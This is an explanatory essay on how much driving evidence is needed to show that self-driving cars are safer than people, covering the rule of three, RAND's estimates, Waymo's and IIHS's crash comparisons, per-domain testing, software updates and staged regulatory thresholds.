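A perfect test score can be weak evidence of a low error rate. An AI that caught all 61 cancers in 10,000 screening examinations could still miss almost 5% of cancers in the long run (3/61, by the rule of three for a 95% confidence limit).

Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so a driverless car would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. To show that it is ten times safer, it would need 3 billion. To show that it matches human drivers in storms, it would need 300 million storm miles, or 6 billion miles in all if storms make up 5% of its driving. The last figure assumes that people die at the same rate per mile in storms as in clear weather. If they die three times as often in storms, 2 billion miles would be enough.

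A car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires 300 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and would finish without one only 22% of the time. A car ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. After one death, the total required distance rises to about 474 million miles, and after two to about 630 million.

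### Early doubts about testing

In the early 1990s Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked whether tests could show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, that takes 3 billion hours without a failure. The invented fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which flew 90 million hours in 30 years, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. Butler and Finelli also considered combining several separately written programs by vote, but showing that the programs fail independently would take just as long.

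Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument at about the same time. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about even odds of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Testing can support much stronger confidence only if the observer had good reasons for confidence beforehand.

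RAND's Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and showing that self-driving cars met it would take 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Their imagined fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would cover about 22 million miles a year, so the test would last more than twelve years. If the cars' death rate was the same as people's, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, GlobalSpec reported. An estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

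In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. She and Kalra argued that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale. They called for other ways to demonstrate safety, and for regulations that adapt as the technology changes.

Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, complained in a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that the RAND paper mentions neither of the two earlier results from computing, though he thinks its conclusion is right. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the symmetrical bell curve, which works badly for very small counts. With one death, the bell curve gives a range of about −1 to 3 for the expected number, while the exact range is 0.03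 to 5.6. The exact method avoids impossible negative numbers, but its range is still wide because deaths are rare.

### Evidence that arrives faster than deaths

Less serious crashes happen far more often than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. In this table, the human injury rates are the ones Waymo uses for comparison, and the miles are those a car would need with no such event at all:

| Event | Human rate | As safe as people | Ten times safer | As safe as people in storms (5% of miles) |
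|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 143 million | 286 million |
| Any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 8 million | 16 million |

A company that uses injuries to predict deaths assumes that the two fall together, but they may not. In Waymo's comparison, about 1 in 18 of the human drivers' injury crashes involves a serious injury or a death, but only 1 in 61 of Waymo's own does. That difference favours the machine, but a machine that rarely had minor crashes and occasionally failed to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed could have a higher share of serious or fatal injury crashes than human drivers.

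A simulator can present thousands of dangerous situations in a day, and it is very good at exposing a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of 14 basic driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as people. A system that crashes this often can be rejected after far fewer than 300 million miles of testing.

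Approving a system on simulated results is harder, because the simulator has to include the hazards the system will face, in realistic proportions. When Waymo replayed the Chandler crashes in simulation with its software in place of the driver who had started each one, the software avoided every crash. But a replay of people's crashes can't include crashes caused by errors that only a machine would make, such as Uber's car repeatedly losing track of which way a pedestrian was walking.

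**Insurance claims.** Claims include many crashes that never reach the police, and they show who had to pay. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people in the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people in the newest cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the human average, so newer vehicles account for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

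Changing Lanes gives this study more weight than most because Swiss Re, as a reinsurer, has its own money at stake when it judges risk. That is a reason to think Swiss Re did the work carefully, but a weaker reason to treat the study as independent, since Waymo supplied its own data and helped write the study.

A regulator can also count earlier evidence from supervised driving, simulation or another city. If that evidence were equivalent to 200 million miles without a death, the car would need only 100 million more to show that it matches human drivers. The dispute is over whether the earlier evidence should count for that much. Ladkin expects such methods to give answers much like RAND's, and he is right unless the prior evidence is both strong and relevant. Miles driven on dry streets in Phoenix, for example, are very weak evidence of safety in snow.

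### Waymo's road record

Waymo drove 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, a distance that would have taken RAND's hypothetical fleet more than four years. By the end of June, Waymo had driven a total of 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

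Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of people in the same areas. Converted to counts, with ranges that treat the human rates as exact, they are:

| Crashes involving | People, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

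The comparison includes crashes that other people caused. The largest gain was at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The smallest clear gain was in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the counts were 9 and 13, a difference that could be due to chance.

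Waymo adjusted the human crash rates to make them comparable with its own. It used police records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. People crash more in dense districts, so it weighted each district by how much its own cars drive there. It also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, and the US has 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a single fleet with the crash rate would therefore make the fleet look worse than it is.

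Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. Any unreported crashes of these kinds would make human drivers look safer than they are.

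### Independent checks

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash report and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged, from all companies, they kept 22%, including 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes.

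Waymo's rate was 68% lower than people's, and the rule for small counts puts the range at about 60% to 76%. Its injury-crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did, and that other drivers ran into them 40% less often.

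The estimated 68% reduction is probably too low, because the study compares all of Waymo's reportable crashes with only the crashes that human drivers reported. If human drivers reported only half of theirs, the reduction would be about 84%.

Waymo's reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was 4% higher than people's, though the sample was small. Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over 21 million miles. The two sources cover different crashes and years, so they needn't match, but a regulator who had judged Austin on the early record could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

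IIHS criticized the crash data more than the cars. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other operators. Teoh and colleagues call their method of reading every report "unsustainable" as fleets grow. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, the researchers want companies to disclose their mileage and to record airbag deployments and injuries on the scales that other federal crash databases use. Waymo supports the changes.

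Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to get around the reading problem by having a language model classify 2,450 crash reports. Where Jang could check the results, the model identified the type of crash correctly 74% of the time. It found only 7 of the 26 cases in which the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, because it tended to adopt the wording of the company that wrote the report. Software can read the reports quickly, but someone still has to correct for the company's wording.

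Jang also measured the effect of empty cars, which have fewer people to injure. About 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. In crashes above a set severity, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of those with human drivers. For driverless cars carrying passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They affect how many crashes lead to injury, but they don't explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Airbags in a Waymo go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag going off in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty seats can't account for most of the reduction.

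### Deaths, good drivers and single conditions

Together these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the same city streets. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a 2025 blog post, describes a neurosurgeon's argument that the results should be treated like those of a drug that works too well to withhold, where doctors stop the trial early and offer the drug to everyone. It also cites two authors who say that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. Their argument fails unless the treated patients die more often than the untreated ones, who may well die of the disease. The neurosurgeon's argument is better, but a drug stays the same after the trial, whereas Waymo's software changes and its cars move to new cities. The results also cover only one company.

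It is still uncertain whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, describes one death in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. Even if that were the only death in 271 million miles, the true rate could be as high as 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so the count of deaths alone can't show that Waymo is safer. Waymo is probably safer, judging by the serious-injury figures and the details of its crashes. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and found that the one most clearly its fault came from a mechanical failure.

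Axios quotes Waymo as saying that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". For serious-injury crashes, the best estimate is about nineteen times safer. But with only three such crashes, the 95% range extends down to a little under seven times. Waymo would need roughly twice as many miles at the same crash rate to prove a factor of ten. For injuries of any kind, the factor is 5.6.

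Comparing Waymo with attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and alert. Waymo says this is why it cannot turn its model of an always-attentive driver into a crash rate. The size of the gap still allows a rough check. If impaired and distracted people drive 10% of all miles, as assumed before, and attentive drivers have as low an injury crash rate as Waymo, then the impaired and distracted must crash about 47 times as often as attentive drivers. That is hard to believe, so Waymo probably has a lower injury crash rate than attentive drivers as a group. We can't make the same comparison with the best human driver, because one person's record is too short.

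The figures also provide little evidence about particular conditions. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that slower streets explain some of the milder injuries. Jacobs also reports that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, which could mean that the cars are worse at night or that they drive more at night. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human traffic counts are yearly averages. Its cities get little or no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where California found the problem with construction zones.

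Small samples can produce impressive percentages by chance. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two. A car that drove exactly like human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

### Why Britain has no number

The British government considered a numerical standard for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or the safety level of the safest drivers. The Department for Transport left it out of the draft principles for several reasons besides the lack of miles driven. Safety varies between types of road, there is little local data, and official statistics don't capture every collision. Some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. A collision rate would also come too late, because ministers must decide whether to authorise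 a vehicle before it has a record on British roads.

The last reason is the strongest. Britain has about one road death per 200 million vehicle-miles (roughly half the American rate), so a vehicle would need some 600 million miles without a death to show that it matches the British rate. No applicant could present that much evidence at an authorisation hearing. The reasons are weaker once the cars are on the road, because ministers must report on the fleet every year and an injury target could become testable after a few million miles. Setting a target for the yearly report would also commit the government in advance to what would count as failure.

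### Checking a floor in every domain

The Guard half of the Gain & Guard Rule forbids a car to be worse than people in any operating domain, so the same problem recurs in each domain. Suppose a car has driven 10 million miles in one domain, where people would have caused 0.1 deaths. If the company must prove that the car is no worse, it needs 300 million miles there, so the rule bans almost every car. If the regulator must prove that the car is worse, the rule catches almost no dangerous cars, because even one three times as deadly as people would have no deaths in those 10 million miles 74% of the time.

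A single death would not show whether a car is safer than human drivers, because a car exactly as safe as they are would have at least one death in that domain about 10% of the time. The newsletter Changing Lanes warns that a regulator might ban a car everywhere because of one chance death, or dismiss a real safety problem as noise. It adds that the test becomes harder as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer deaths to count.

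It proposes judging each domain on injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations, which are much more common than deaths and so provide evidence after far fewer miles. In a domain with 1% of Waymo's miles, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes if the domain was typical of the streets Waymo uses. If the car had four or fewer, that would show with 95% confidence that it was safer, and a car with Waymo's overall record would meet that standard 96% of the time. Only 0.03 deaths would be expected over the same miles, too few to show whether the car was safer.

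To judge a car by its injuries or claims, regulators still need the human rate under the same conditions, and nobody has the traffic counts to calculate it for storms or night driving. They can set a fixed limit on traffic violations without a human rate, because they can count violations directly. Families for Safe Streets already proposes reviewing, suspending and finally revoking a company's permission to operate if its cars persistently break the law, for example by passing stopped school buses, even when nobody is hurt. However, violations can't show that the car is worse than people, because regulators have no reliable count of how often people commit them.

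Changing Lanes also recommends that states agree on a shared list of domains, with a minimum sample for each, before anyone sees the results. This keeps companies and regulators from drawing domain boundaries to make the results look better or worse. The list should be short, because a car exactly as safe as people would fail two or three of 50 domains by chance if each were tested at the 95% level.

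### After a software update

All these calculations assume that the car will be the same over the next 100 million miles as it was over the last. Koopman points out that every software update, change of equipment and new service area makes the old record a less reliable guide to future safety. Waymo combines all its software releases in one figure, as researchers commonly do for other safety technology, because separate figures would be less certain.

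Combining the miles driven by different software versions shows whether the programme has prevented injuries, but it can hide a recent fault. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled in the last tenth of its miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 80%. If the company released one major update a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 63 injury crashes in that distance, enough for a useful test, but only three or four serious ones and 0.17 deaths.

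Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested an update directly in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. They ran two versions of Transpara, the product that radiologists used in the Swedish MASAI trial, on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The newer version became available to clinics in December 2024, two years after MASAI stopped enrolling women, so the trial's results are not evidence about that version.

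| Given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| False alarms by the radiologists (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |

The update was better overall, but not on the interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed. It also gave its top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had wrongly recalled, which might encourage radiologists to repeat those mistakes. In a programme like MASAI's, where a score of 10 sends a mammogram to a second radiologist, the update would also change which mammograms get a second reader.

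Many individual cancers changed score in ways the totals don't show. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it, so the count barely changed even though almost a quarter of the cases switched. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 rose and 11 fell, and both radiologists had thought the images in 3 of those 11 cases at least moderately suspicious. A clinic that had learned which cancers the old version tended to miss would have to learn this again for the new version.

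The Norwegian study also shows that testing an update can take much less evidence than the original approval. Both versions read the same images, so chance differences between patients cancel out, and 58 gains against 11 losses is convincing. A company can compare two versions of a self-driving system by replaying recorded drives through both and looking at the cases where they behave differently, since a car can't repeat a drive under identical conditions. This works for testing perception but less well for testing driving, because a recording can't show how other people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Regulators would also have to refresh the archive of recordings, since developers who know its contents can train for it.

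### Bars that tighten as evidence grows

The decision to deploy a new system has to be made before there is enough evidence to measure its injury rate precisely. In September 2020, shortly before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Even with no injuries, that distance could rule out only rates above about 40 injury crashes per million miles, some 20 times the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo relied on other evidence, including 20 million miles that were nearly all supervised. In each new place, it began with people driving, then used the software under supervision, and finally used the software alone.

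A regulator can also apply the bar in steps, using the rule of three to limit each one. After *n* miles without a given kind of crash, the rate is probably below 3/*n*, so another *n* miles should bring at most about three such crashes. Letting a fleet no more than double its total miles between reviews therefore limits the harm to the public, even if the fleet's record so far was lucky. Nine doublings would take a fleet from 1 million miles to more than 500 million.

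The Gain & Guard proposal sets thresholds in stages, requiring a system to be twice as safe as people, then four times, and then ten times for full deployment. The thresholds fit this approach if regulators measure safety by injuries. A car with Waymo's injury rate would need about 5 million miles to prove that it was twice as safe, and about 35 million to prove that it was four times as safe. It could never prove that it was ten times as safe, because its injury rate isn't that low, so a regulator who wanted a factor of ten would have to decide early whether it applied to all injuries or only to serious ones.

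Before the cars start driving, regulators should fix the mileage at which they will check each stage. If a company could ask for a verdict every month, it would eventually pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. Regulators also need rules for moving a system back a stage, for example when a major update changes how the car drives or when injuries rise in one domain. The first stage requires every company to report its miles.
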